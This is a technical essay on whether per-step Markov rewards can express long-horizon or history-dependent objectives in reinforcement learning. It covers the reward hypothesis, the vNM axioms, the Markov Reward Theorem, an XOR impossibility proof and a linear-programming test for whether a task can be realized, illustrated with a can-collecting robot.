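# Whole-trajectory preferences and per-step rewards: do long-horizon AI objectives need non-Markovian specification?

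## Rewards, histories and what it means to express an objective

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to maximize its total reward. Usually, each reward depends only on the situation the agent was in, the action it took and the situation that followed. Researchers call this a Markov reward, or per-step reward. They have used it to teach robots to walk, for instance, by giving a reward at each moment in proportion to the robot's forward motion.

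Some requests fit this scheme badly. Suppose an operator tells an agent never to take more than a fixed amount of total risk in a day. The same risky action in the same situation is then acceptable in the morning but unacceptable in the evening if the agent has used up its allowance in between. Or suppose the agent must always stay able to return to where it started. It need not go back, but whether it could depends on how its surroundings work, which no single step reveals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call this a modal task, meaning that success depends on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. Researchers disagree about how much trouble such requests make for per-step reward, partly because they have different ideas of what it takes for a reward to "express" an objective.

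### States, policies and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning, has an example that can illustrate the basic terms, a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state is the description of the situation on which the agent bases its choice, and here it is the battery's charge, high or low. The actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, and, when the charge is low, to return to base to recharge. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Searching on a high charge sometimes reduces it to low, and searching on a low charge sometimes drains the battery, so that someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it. The reward is the number of cans the robot collects on that step, or −3 for a rescue.

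A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it always gives the same action in the same situation. The policy "search when high, recharge when low" is both. A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions in one run, such as high, search, high, search, low, recharge, and so on. The history is the part of the trajectory so far.

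The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Since a run may go on for ever, the usual formula shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If a search brings in two cans on average and γ is 0.9, the three steps listed above contribute 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 0 = 3.8 to the return. The robot's trajectory depends partly on chance, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories a policy might produce. Ranking all the policies from worst to best by expected return gives a policy ordering.

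### "Markov" is relative to a description of the state

The textbook chapter calls the Markov property "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". A state has the property if it includes everything about the past that affects the future. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines a reward as Markovian if it depends only on the most recent transition. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore also depends on the state, because what the designer puts into the state determines what a transition contains.

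The can-collecting robot's operator might allow at most three searches a day on a low charge, because each one could leave the robot stranded. If the state is only "high" or "low", no per-step reward can penalise the fourth such search and spare the first three, because the state doesn't record how many came before. If the designer adds a counter to the state, the fourth search starts from "low, three used", and an ordinary per-step reward can penalise searching there. The counter changes neither the office nor the objective. Researchers call this state augmentation, and *RM-VLM* (2026) describes a common version, the reward machine, which is a small automaton that takes events as input and selects the reward that applies next. If S is the set of environment states and U the set of the automaton's own states, a reward that is non-Markovian over S becomes Markovian over the pairs S × U.

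The information that a task depends on but an agent's observations lack is often mundane. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) describes an agent that moves among items such as a pickaxe, an apple and a door, and sees an image of its surroundings. The image shows where the agent is now but not which items it has already visited, so a task that depends on those visits is non-Markovian relative to the image. The physical world in such a case can still be Markovian, with only the reward depending on the past. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) treats this combination, in which the reward is a function of the whole sequence of states so far. A claim that an objective is non-Markovian is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the state description.

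### Three senses of "express"

Even with the state fixed, "this reward expresses that objective" can mean three things. The weakest is that the reward makes the right policy optimal. A stronger meaning is that it ranks all policies correctly, including bad and mediocre ones. The strongest is that the same reward ranks all policies correctly in every environment, whatever the transition function.

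The optimality sense is nearly trivial to satisfy, because a per-step reward can make any stationary, deterministic policy optimal. The reward is +1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets +1 on every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9, which is the highest possible return. A single departure after t steps lowers the return by 2γᵗ, and nothing the agent does later can make up for it. Skalse and Abate give the construction with rewards of 0 and −1; doubling those rewards and adding 1 to each gives the version here without changing the order of the policies.

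The construction covers only stationary, deterministic policies. No per-step reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if the mixture is optimal then so is playing rock every time. While the state is just the charge, no reward can do this for a policy that depends on history either, such as "search on a low charge, but only three times a day", because the prescribed action differs between moments that have the same state and therefore the same rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a smaller exception with a state that the agent never reaches. A robot that starts on a high charge and always waits will never reach a low one, so no reward can make "wait when high, recharge when low" score better from the start than "wait when high, search when low". This exception is harmless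 because the two policies produce the same behaviour.

A more serious complaint is that the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward, which leaves the agent very little to work out. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar objection to any definition of goals in terms of behaviour, because such a definition reduces the agent's computation to carrying out a policy somebody has already chosen. The paper starts from preferences over histories instead.

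Most of the impossibility results use the ranking sense, and the robot example shows why it matters. Suppose a search brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in one. Suppose also that a search lowers a high charge half the time, that a search on a low charge ends in a rescue half the time, and that γ is 0.9. Starting from a high charge, the robot's six stationary, deterministic policies have the expected returns below. The three that wait on a high charge share a row because they never reach a low charge.

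| Policy (on high charge / on low charge) | Reward for cans, −3 for a rescue | +1/−1 reward built for the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Search / recharge | 13.8 | 10 |
| Search / wait | 11.8 | −6.4 |
| Wait / any action | 10 | −10 |
| Search / search | 8.8 | 1 |

Both rewards rank the same policy first but order the others very differently. The policy that keeps searching on a low battery, and so keeps needing rescue, comes last under the original reward but second under the +1/−1 reward. If training stops short of the optimum, an agent trained on the +1/−1 reward could well end up with this policy.

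Skalse and Abate prefer the ranking sense because training in a complex environment, such as a robotics problem, rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to put the suboptimal policies that training might produce in the right order. Subramani and colleagues adopt the same standard for the same reason. They add that an ordering of policies holds strictly more information than a division into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it will reveal any difference in expressive power that the division reveals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue similarly, by analogy with language, that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning only from the preferences over behaviour that it helps to represent.

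The ranking sense is a demanding standard, though, because a reward fails it by ranking a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even a pair that no training run would come near. A proof that no per-step reward expresses some objective therefore does not show that an agent trained on a close approximation would behave badly. Skalse and Abate leave the question of how much such an agent would lose for further work.

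The every-environment sense matters for requests like the one about returning to the start. A designer who knows the building can list every place the agent cannot return from and penalise the agent for entering any of them. That per-step reward ranks the policies correctly in that building, but locking one door makes the list wrong. Skalse and Abate call such a reward "contingently" equivalent to the instruction, and prove that no per-step reward is "robustly" equivalent to it, meaning equivalent under every transition function. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

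How much this matters depends on how well the designer knows the environment beforehand. Skalse and Abate think it matters a great deal, because much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for unknown environments. Subramani and colleagues compare ways of specifying objectives "in all environments", a phrase that is easy to misread. They allow a different specification for each environment, which is a much weaker requirement than one reward for all of them.

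### The vNM axioms

A ranking of policies has to come from somewhere, and decision theory offers an old account of what a reasonable one looks like. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, now known as the vNM axioms, on preferences between lotteries, where a lottery yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. In reinforcement learning the outcomes can be whole trajectories, and each policy then amounts to a lottery over them. In plain words the axioms are:

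- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

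Independence is the axiom people dispute most often. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defends it by supposing that the coin has already been tossed but the result is hidden. The choice between A and B makes no difference if the coin has landed on C, and the agent prefers A if it hasn't.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function gives each outcome a number and the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of that number. With trajectories as outcomes, the function is a trajectory utility, which can have much less structure than a per-step reward. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, the axioms alone allow a separate, unrelated number for every trajectory, and the best policy may have to consult the agent's entire past. Bowling and colleagues divide a trajectory utility into per-step rewards by defining each reward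 as the change in utility that the step brings about. In general, that change depends on the whole history, so they need a fifth axiom to make the rewards Markovian.

There are four views on these results. The first is the reward hypothesis, that per-step reward can express all goals and purposes, and Bowling and colleagues have worked out the exact conditions under which it is true. The second is that per-step reward is not enough, which Abel and colleagues and Skalse and Abate argue by giving objectives that no per-step reward can express. The third, found in work on reward machines, including *RM-VLM*, is that the state lacks information that added memory can supply. The fourth, based on the results of Subramani and colleagues, is that even a trajectory utility cannot express some aims, such as making a certain trajectory at least 50% likely while not caring about any probability above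 that. The views differ on whether a rational agent may have preferences that violate the axioms or depend on the past, whether preferences over whole trajectories make an agent safer, and which of these objectives an agent can be trained to pursue in practice.

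## The case that per-step reward is enough

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook that describes the can-collecting robot, proposed the reward hypothesis on a web page in 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and "scalar" means it is a single number. An agent with several concerns, such as speed and safety, therefore needs a way to combine them into one number. Abel and colleagues credit the hypothesis jointly to Sutton and the computer scientist Michael Littman.

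Sutton distinguishes reward from pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, which reports a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training for a later achievement. Sutton also thinks that an agent maximizing a single number can have many subordinate aims. The Decoder lists the reward hypothesis among the three principles of OaK, his proposed design for agents that learn everything from experience. In a lecture covered by The Tech (2026), he described how such an agent would set its own sub-problems, all in pursuit of reward.

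*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence arises from maximizing reward. A squirrel that minimizes its hunger, for example, needs perception to pick good nuts, memory to find the ones it buried and enough social skill to mislead thieves. AlphaZero discovered new opening sequences in Go although its reward was 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 or −1. This claim is separate from the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can represent rather than the abilities an agent acquires by pursuing any such goal, and either could be true without the other. Sutton limited the claim's scope in an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), where he said that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution".

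### Preferences over histories

Sutton's sentence is too loose to prove or refute, so Bowling and colleagues start by defining its terms. They define a goal, independently of the environment, as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. The environment limits which histories can happen, and the agent's policy then determines how likely each one is. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onward, its distribution of histories always ranks at least as high under the goal, even if the ranking changed back and forth before then.

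On the reward side, every step t has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. A step here is one observation together with the action that follows it. The value of a run is

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

A discount that can vary by step lets one formula cover several familiar set-ups. A constant discount of 0.9 gives the ordinary discounted return. A constant discount of 1 gives the plain sum of rewards, so a policy with a higher average reward per step eventually comes out ahead. A discount of 0 at a given step cancels all later rewards, which is how the formula represents the end of a game. Bowling and colleagues leave aside hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones.

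The four vNM axioms give every history a utility u, but rewards derived from u alone may depend on the entire past, which an agent with limited memory might be unable to store. A fifth axiom, temporal indifference, removes this dependence.

The axiom relies on preferences between lotteries to show how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Suppose a designer is indifferent between a coin toss that yields A or D and one that yields B or C. Then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), which rearranges to u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). The designer therefore prefers A to B by exactly as much as C to D. Lotteries with uneven odds can likewise show that one gap is, say, 0.9 times another.

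Now write t·h for the history that begins with step t and continues with h. Temporal indifference requires each step t to have a number γ(t) such that, for any histories h₁ and h₂, the designer is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t·h₁ with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise h₂
- t·h₂ with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise h₁

In other words, putting t in front of any two futures multiplies the gap between them by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, the axiom means that a designer who will get h₁ or h₂ with equal probability doesn't mind which one t delays.

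### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies the four vNM axioms and temporal indifference if and only if some per-step reward, with some step-dependent discount, represents it. The proof is short. By the vNM axioms, indifference between the two lotteries means that their expected utilities are equal. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h₁) + γ(t)u(h₂) = u(t·h₂) + γ(t)u(h₁).

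This holds for any two histories, so h₂ can be the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet. A vNM utility has no natural zero, which leaves the proof free to set the utility of the empty history to 0. The second term then disappears, and t·h₂ is simply t. Calling its utility r(t), and writing h for h₁, gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The reward r(t) depends on the step t and on nothing before it. Applying the equation again to h, and then to what remains of h, gives the discounted sum above. Conversely, if the last equation holds, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h, so this difference is the same for h₁ and h₂, and the equation before the last one follows. The current version of the paper links to a formalization of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, so any disagreement is about the premises.

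Suppose the can-collecting robot's operator assigns a utility of 2 to a step that brings in two cans, 1 to a step that brings in one, and 3.8 to two two-can steps in a row. If the operator's preferences obey the axioms, the discount γ on a two-can step must be 0.9, because 3.8 = 2 + γ × 2. A two-can step followed by a one-can step must then have a utility of 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. Putting a two-can step first reduces the utility gap between a two-can step and a one-can step from 1 to 0.9. The two lotteries have equal utility, since (3.8 + 0.9 × 1)/1.9 and (2.9 + 0.9 × 2)/1.9 are both about 2.47. Assigning 3.3 to the mixed pair would violate the axiom, because it implies a discount of 1.3 on the same two-can step.

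Bowling and colleagues turn this kind of inference into an algorithm. It sorts single steps and doubled steps by preference, finds the odds at which the designer would trade each one for a lottery between the best and the worst, and calculates every reward and discount from the results. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps.

An objective can also fail the test. Suppose the operator allows one search a day on a low charge. At the start of the day, the operator prefers such a search to waiting, but after the first one prefers waiting. The gap in value between the two futures has changed sign, so the discount on the first search would have to be negative, which the axiom forbids. Adding a count of these searches to the state removes the conflict, because the first and second searches are then different steps.

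The theorem allows this repair. In a second version, the preferences belong to a designer whose observations may differ from the agent's and can include the state of a reward machine. The designer multiplies each reward by all the discounts so far before passing it to the agent. The number the agent receives can therefore depend on earlier steps, even though r depends only on the latest one.

### Why the discount varies by step

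The idea behind temporal indifference is older than reinforcement learning. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with the first axiomatic account of discounted utility over time, published in 1960. Koopmans required preferences to be stationary. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh summarize it, changing the initial segment of two outcomes should not affect how they compare. Economists in this tradition mostly considered streams of consumption or income and usually assumed that outcomes were certain, so their results do not transfer directly to an agent whose actions have random effects.

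Pitis argues that a rational agent doesn't have to discount at a constant rate, using the example of a walker on a cliff. There are three parallel paths, and the walker can jump down from one to the next but cannot climb back up. Walking forever on the low, middle and high paths has utilities of 100, 0 and 50. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that include jumps, and none of these values seems irrational. But a per-step reward that fits the best routes with a constant discount of 0.9 gives two of the paths utilities of −30 and −20, reversing their order. The same reversal happens for every constant discount below 1.

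A simpler version with different numbers shows why. Suppose on each of two paths, jumping down now is worth 80 and jumping after one more step is worth 70. With a constant discount γ, the extra step must have a reward of 70 − 80γ on both paths. Walking forever is then worth (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ) on both, which is −20 when γ is 0.9. So no constant discount can represent the values of a designer who thinks walking forever is worth 50 on one path and 0 on the other. Letting the discount differ between paths solves this. On the first path, a discount of 2/3 and a reward of 16⅔ per step give 70 for the delayed jump and 50 for walking forever. On the second, a discount of 7/8 and a reward of 0 give 70 and 0.

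Pitis derives this more flexible form from seven axioms. Four are a version of the vNM axioms. Under the other three, differences between policies don't matter if they never affect what happens, the agent ranks its plans the same way just before and just after taking an action, and events in the very distant future eventually make no difference. The axioms give each state-action pair its own reward and discount. The discount may exceed 1 in places as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

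For any constant discount factor γ below 1, Pitis constructs a reward that keeps the same policy optimal, with the same value as before. In the simpler example, the agent would still jump immediately. But such a reward can rank the suboptimal policies wrongly, so it expresses the objective in the optimality sense but may not in the ranking sense.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar result by adding one axiom, memorylessness, to the four vNM axioms. Under memorylessness, an agent's preferences between futures from a given state don't depend on what came before. Each step t then has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t), and the utility of t followed by a future h is u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h). Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to temporal indifference if the discount is allowed to exceed 1.

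Memorylessness requires only that the direction of a preference stay the same whatever came before. To get a plain sum of rewards, in which every multiplier is 1, the strength of the preference must stay the same too. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call this stronger axiom additivity. It lets an agent improve any part of a trajectory separately from the rest. A robot with additive preferences that assigns a value of 1 to one more can in the morning assigns it the same value in the afternoon, after any number of searches. A plain sum can still imitate a constant discount of 0.9 if every step has an extra 10% chance of ending the run.

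They also describe a more restrictive case, in which only the start and end states matter. The utility of a trajectory is then the difference between two numbers, one for each of those states. This suits chess or tennis, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance. Additive per-step reward covers both kinds of sport, as long as the judges score a routine move by move.

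### The Bellman argument

Even a designer who doubts the axioms has a practical reason to want them to hold. When they do, an agent can find the best policy without comparing whole histories. The method goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who in the 1950s related the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over actions of the expected value of [r + γV(s′)]

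Here s′ is the next state, and V(s) is the highest expected return the agent can get from s. This is the Bellman equation. Dynamic programming solves it by guessing V(s) for every state, then repeatedly replacing each guess with the value of the right-hand side.

The can-collecting robot has the same rewards and probabilities as before, with γ at 0.9, and both states start with a value of 0. After one pass, a high charge is worth 2, from searching, and a low charge is worth 1, from waiting. After two passes the values are 3.35 and 1.9, and waiting is still the best action on a low charge. On the third pass, recharging becomes better, at 0.9 × 3.35 = 3.0 compared with 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.7 for waiting, because the value of a high charge has risen enough to make up for a step without cans. Further passes bring the values to 13.8 for a high charge and 12.4 for a low one.

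At that point, checking that the policy is optimal takes only a comparison of single actions:

| Charge | Search | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13.8 | 13.4 | – |
| Low | 11.3 | 12.2 | 12.4 |

Each entry is the expected return from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. The robot has only five state-action pairs to consider. With an unrestricted trajectory utility, it would have to consider whole trajectories, and since it always has at least two actions available, there are more than a million action sequences after twenty steps.

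The shortcut works because the past does not affect which continuation is best, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show for memoryless preferences. If a run has followed τ so far and continues with τ′, its total utility is u(τ) + m(τ)u(τ′), where m(τ) is the product of the multipliers along τ. The agent can no longer change u(τ), and m(τ) is positive, so the continuation with the highest expected utility is the same for every τ that leads to the current state. Some optimal policy therefore depends only on the current state, provided that the state contains everything needed to predict what comes next and that the relevant values are finite.

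These advantages explain much of the appeal of per-step reward, but they are not evidence that it can express every goal. Abel and Ho observe that the historical use of rewards has had much less to do with what they can express than with what they make easy to compute.

### What the theorem asks of a goal

The Markov Reward Theorem holds in both directions, so no per-step reward can express a preference that violates any of the five axioms. Bowling and colleagues therefore present their result as neither confirming nor refuting Sutton's hypothesis. David Abel, one of Bowling's co-authors, is more critical in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where he, Ho and Harutyunyan argue that writing down a per-step reward forces the goal to obey the five axioms, whether or not it should.

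Their main example concerns completeness. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared, and it is not obvious how to measure a walk on the beach and breakfast on a common scale. Completeness allows the designer to be indifferent between the two, but indifference commits the designer to preferring a slightly better breakfast to the original walk. Someone who thinks the two are incomparable can reject that. Independence can also be challenged because it excludes some common attitudes to risk, and Bowling and colleagues themselves show that an objective with a limit on expected cost can violate it. Skalse and Abate's *The Reward Hypothesis is False* goes further and argues from three classes of tasks, including risk-averse ones, that the hypothesis is wrong.

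A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a goal has to be coherent before anyone can pursue it, and that when people violate the axioms, this shows only that people are imperfect. Bowling and colleagues make a limited version of this reply, noting that experiments on human irrationality concern how people behave, not how they would express their goals. The reply is fairly strong for transitivity, because someone with circular preferences has no best option to aim for. It is much weaker for temporal indifference, which Bowling and colleagues introduce because a per-step reward requires it.

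Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh offer an independent reason for the closely related axiom of memorylessness. If the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, they find it reasonable that it should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. But a state that is sufficient for prediction may leave out something the designer cares about. The number of risky searches the robot has already made doesn't affect how its battery behaves, but it may matter a great deal to the operator. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that some goals are not memoryless, and suggest adding information about the past to the state in those cases. Goals without a risk limit can run into this difficulty too. Even an instruction to choose different actions in two states, which Abel and colleagues use as a counterexample, violates temporal indifference.

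## Rules that link choices made at different points

One of the simplest instructions that per-step reward cannot express is to do different things in two places. Suppose the can-collecting robot can also collect waste paper, and it switches between two floors after every action. Its operator wants cans from one floor and paper from the other, but doesn't mind which floor supplies which. Whether the robot should collect cans on the second floor depends on what it collects on the first. Abel and colleagues used a rule of this form as a counterexample in their 2021 study of what per-step reward can express.

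### Three kinds of task

The study imagines a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, by means of a reward. Alice's task can take three forms:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice divides the stationary, deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward realizes the task if every acceptable policy has the highest possible expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.
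- **A partial order on policies.** Alice ranks some pairs of policies and may leave other pairs unranked. The expected returns from the starting state must agree with every ranking she gives.
- **A partial order on trajectories.** Alice ranks trajectories of some fixed length N, and their discounted returns over those N steps must agree with her rankings.

The second form lets Alice distinguish between failures. If the task is only to reach a goal quickly, walking into a fire and standing still both fail, but she may think walking into the fire is much worse. With the third form, she can ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

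The study's main negative result, Theorem 4.1, is that for each of the three forms, some environments have tasks that no per-step reward can realize. Abel and Ho's later informal restatement, that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no per-step reward can realize, is too strong. In an environment with a single state, a policy is a choice of one action, so Alice can realize any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 to each acceptable action and 0 to the rest.

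### The two-floor proof

CP is the policy of collecting cans on the first floor and paper on the second, and PC, CC and PP are the other three policies. The operator accepts only CP and PC. Logicians call this pattern XOR, or "exclusive or", because exactly one of the two floors must supply paper.

The robot starts on the first floor and is there on every second step, whatever it collects. With a discount of 0.9, its visits to the first floor have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, or about 5.26, and its visits to the second have a total weight of about 4.74. The expected return of any policy is therefore a sum of two separate contributions. For CP it is

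V(CP) = 5.26 × r(first floor, cans) + 4.74 × r(second floor, paper).

Adding V(PC) brings in the other two rewards, for paper on the first floor and cans on the second. V(CC) and V(PP) together contain the same four terms, so

V(CP) + V(PC) = V(CC) + V(PP).

Suppose CP and PC are both optimal, with a return of M. The right-hand side is then 2M, so the returns of CC and PP must also sum to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M, and the two policies the operator wanted to exclude are also optimal. The same sum rules out a suitable reward for two-step trajectories. No suitable reward exists for a policy order either, since a set of acceptable policies is a policy order with two ranks.

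Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. Some tasks that fail the stricter standard meet this one. For example, if the operator wants cans from at least one floor, and so rejects only PP, a reward of 1 for cans and 0 for paper gives returns of 10 for CC, 5.26 for CP, 4.74 for PC and 0 for PP. No reward could make the first three equal without making PP equal too. XOR still fails the weaker standard, because CP and PC together have the same total return as CC and PP, so CP and PC can't each have a higher return than both CC and PP.

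Changing the discount or the way the robot moves between floors makes no difference either. If two policies are both optimal, the agent can follow one in some states and the other elsewhere without losing expected return. Skalse and Abate generalize this, showing that a set of policies can be the complete set of optimal policies for some reward only if it allows actions to be mixed freely, state by state. A rule that links the choice in one state to the choice in another prohibits some of those mixtures.

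Several rewards together can sometimes express a rule that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. A single reward with a pass mark can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies only if a flat boundary can separate their points. No flat boundary can do this in the XOR case, because the four points are the corners of a parallelogram, with the acceptable policies at opposite corners. Miura's solution uses two rewards, each with its own pass mark. For the robot, the first reward would be +1 for collecting paper, with a pass mark of 2, and the second would be −1 for collecting paper, with a pass mark of −8. The discounted amount of paper must then be between 2 and 8, which admits CP at 4.74 and PC at 5.26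 but excludes CC at 0 and PP at 10. However, a robot that chooses at random on every visit also passes, with an average of 5, although it often collects the same material on both floors.

### Keeping to one direction

One of Abel and colleagues' examples is an agent on a grid that is told to "always move in the same direction". The state is the agent's current cell, and the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Suppose each run starts in a random cell. If a Markov reward makes "always right" and "always up" both optimal, then both moves are optimal in every cell where the agent has room to make them. A policy that goes right in some cells and up in others is therefore also optimal, even though it breaks the instruction.

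The missing information is the direction of the agent's first move. If the designer adds it to the state, the reward can be 1 for the first move and for every later move in the same direction, and 0 for any other move. With a discount of 0.9, a straight run earns the maximum return of 10, and a deviation after t steps reduces the return by 0.9ᵗ. An agent trained on this reward might go right from one starting cell and up from another. None of the original four policies does this, but an operator who only wants each run to be straight would have no reason to object.

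If every run starts in the same cell, the example is much weaker. The four straight paths from that cell never cross, so a reward for moving outwards along each path keeps the agent on whichever one it picks. This reward still fails to realize the set of four policies, but only because it cannot distinguish "always right" from a policy that differs only in cells the agent never enters.

This is the same harmless exception as the robot that never reaches a low charge. Miura excludes such cases by requiring that acceptable and unacceptable policies never have the same discounted visits to states and actions. CP and CC, by contrast, differ in what the robot collects.

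In a research post about the study, Abel and colleagues give a version that holds even with a fixed start. An agent has to circle a central obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. If both circuits are optimal, so is moving clockwise from one cell and counterclockwise from the next, which leaves the agent stepping back and forth between the two cells forever.

### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

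Abel and colleagues also have a positive result. For any finite environment and any task of the three kinds, an algorithm either finds a reward that realizes the task or reports that there isn't one. It relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards,

V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) × R(s, a),

where ρ(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy π is expected to take action a in state s. The environment and the policy determine ρ, so only the rewards are unknown, and "this policy has a higher return than that one" becomes a linear inequality. A linear program is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of such conditions while making some quantity as large as possible.

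For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

1. List the "fringe", meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Calculate ρ for each acceptable policy and each fringe policy.
3. Require all the acceptable policies to have equal returns, and each fringe policy to fall short of them by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above 0, return those rewards. Otherwise, report that none exist.

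The rewards must be bounded above and below, because otherwise doubling them all would double ε. In the two-floor case, step 3 requires the returns of CC and PP each to fall short of M by ε. But those returns must add up to 2M, so ε cannot be above 0 and the algorithm reports failure.

The calculation is short because it only has to check the fringe. An agent with three actions in each of twenty states has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but a single acceptable policy has only 40 neighbours that differ from it in one state. Checking these is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by a series of single-state changes that each improve it. A series that starts at an unacceptable policy has to pass through the fringe to reach the acceptable set. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, which is itself worse than every acceptable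 one.

The linear program thus grows in proportion to the number of acceptable policies and their neighbours, and standard methods solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. That size includes Alice's list, which would be enormous for a task that accepts half of all policies. The polynomial-time result also requires that rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if Alice can use only rewards of 0 and 1, deciding whether a reward fits a given policy order is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

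Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* using these algorithms to detect when a state description is insufficient for a task. A designer could run this check before training and, if the description is insufficient, look for something to add to the state, such as the first direction in the grid example.

### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues tested whether inexpressible tasks are rare by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and running the algorithm on each set. The standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and a fixed but randomly chosen transition function, and the standard set contained two policies. They varied, one at a time, the number of states, the number of actions, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the set, and how much its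 policies differed from each other.

In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible. The expressible fraction fell as the sets grew and as their policies differed more from one another. More sets were expressible under the weaker standard, which lets acceptable policies have different returns. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

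They conclude that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases. That is true of random sets of policies, but the mixing condition makes those sets very likely to fail. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies. If every policy visits every state, then for two policies to be the only optimal ones, they must differ in exactly one state, because otherwise mixing them would produce other optimal policies. Only 8 of the 80 possible partners for a given policy meet that condition, so a random pair has a one in ten chance of being expressible. People don't choose acceptable policies at random, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often the tasks they care about would be inexpressible.

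A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm has built. The environment was a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. Both acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent chose a safe direction and relied on slipping to make progress. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies with the constructed reward. It settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Abel and colleagues expected the fast learning because the set of acceptable policies already contained so much information about the right behaviour.

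### One task in several environments

Theorem 4.7 concerns a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face. For example, the agent may be in either of two buildings, each with two rooms, A and B, and two buttons in each room. In the first building, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. In the second, the effects are reversed. The agent starts in either room with equal probability, and Alice wants it to press button 1 in A and button 2 in B.

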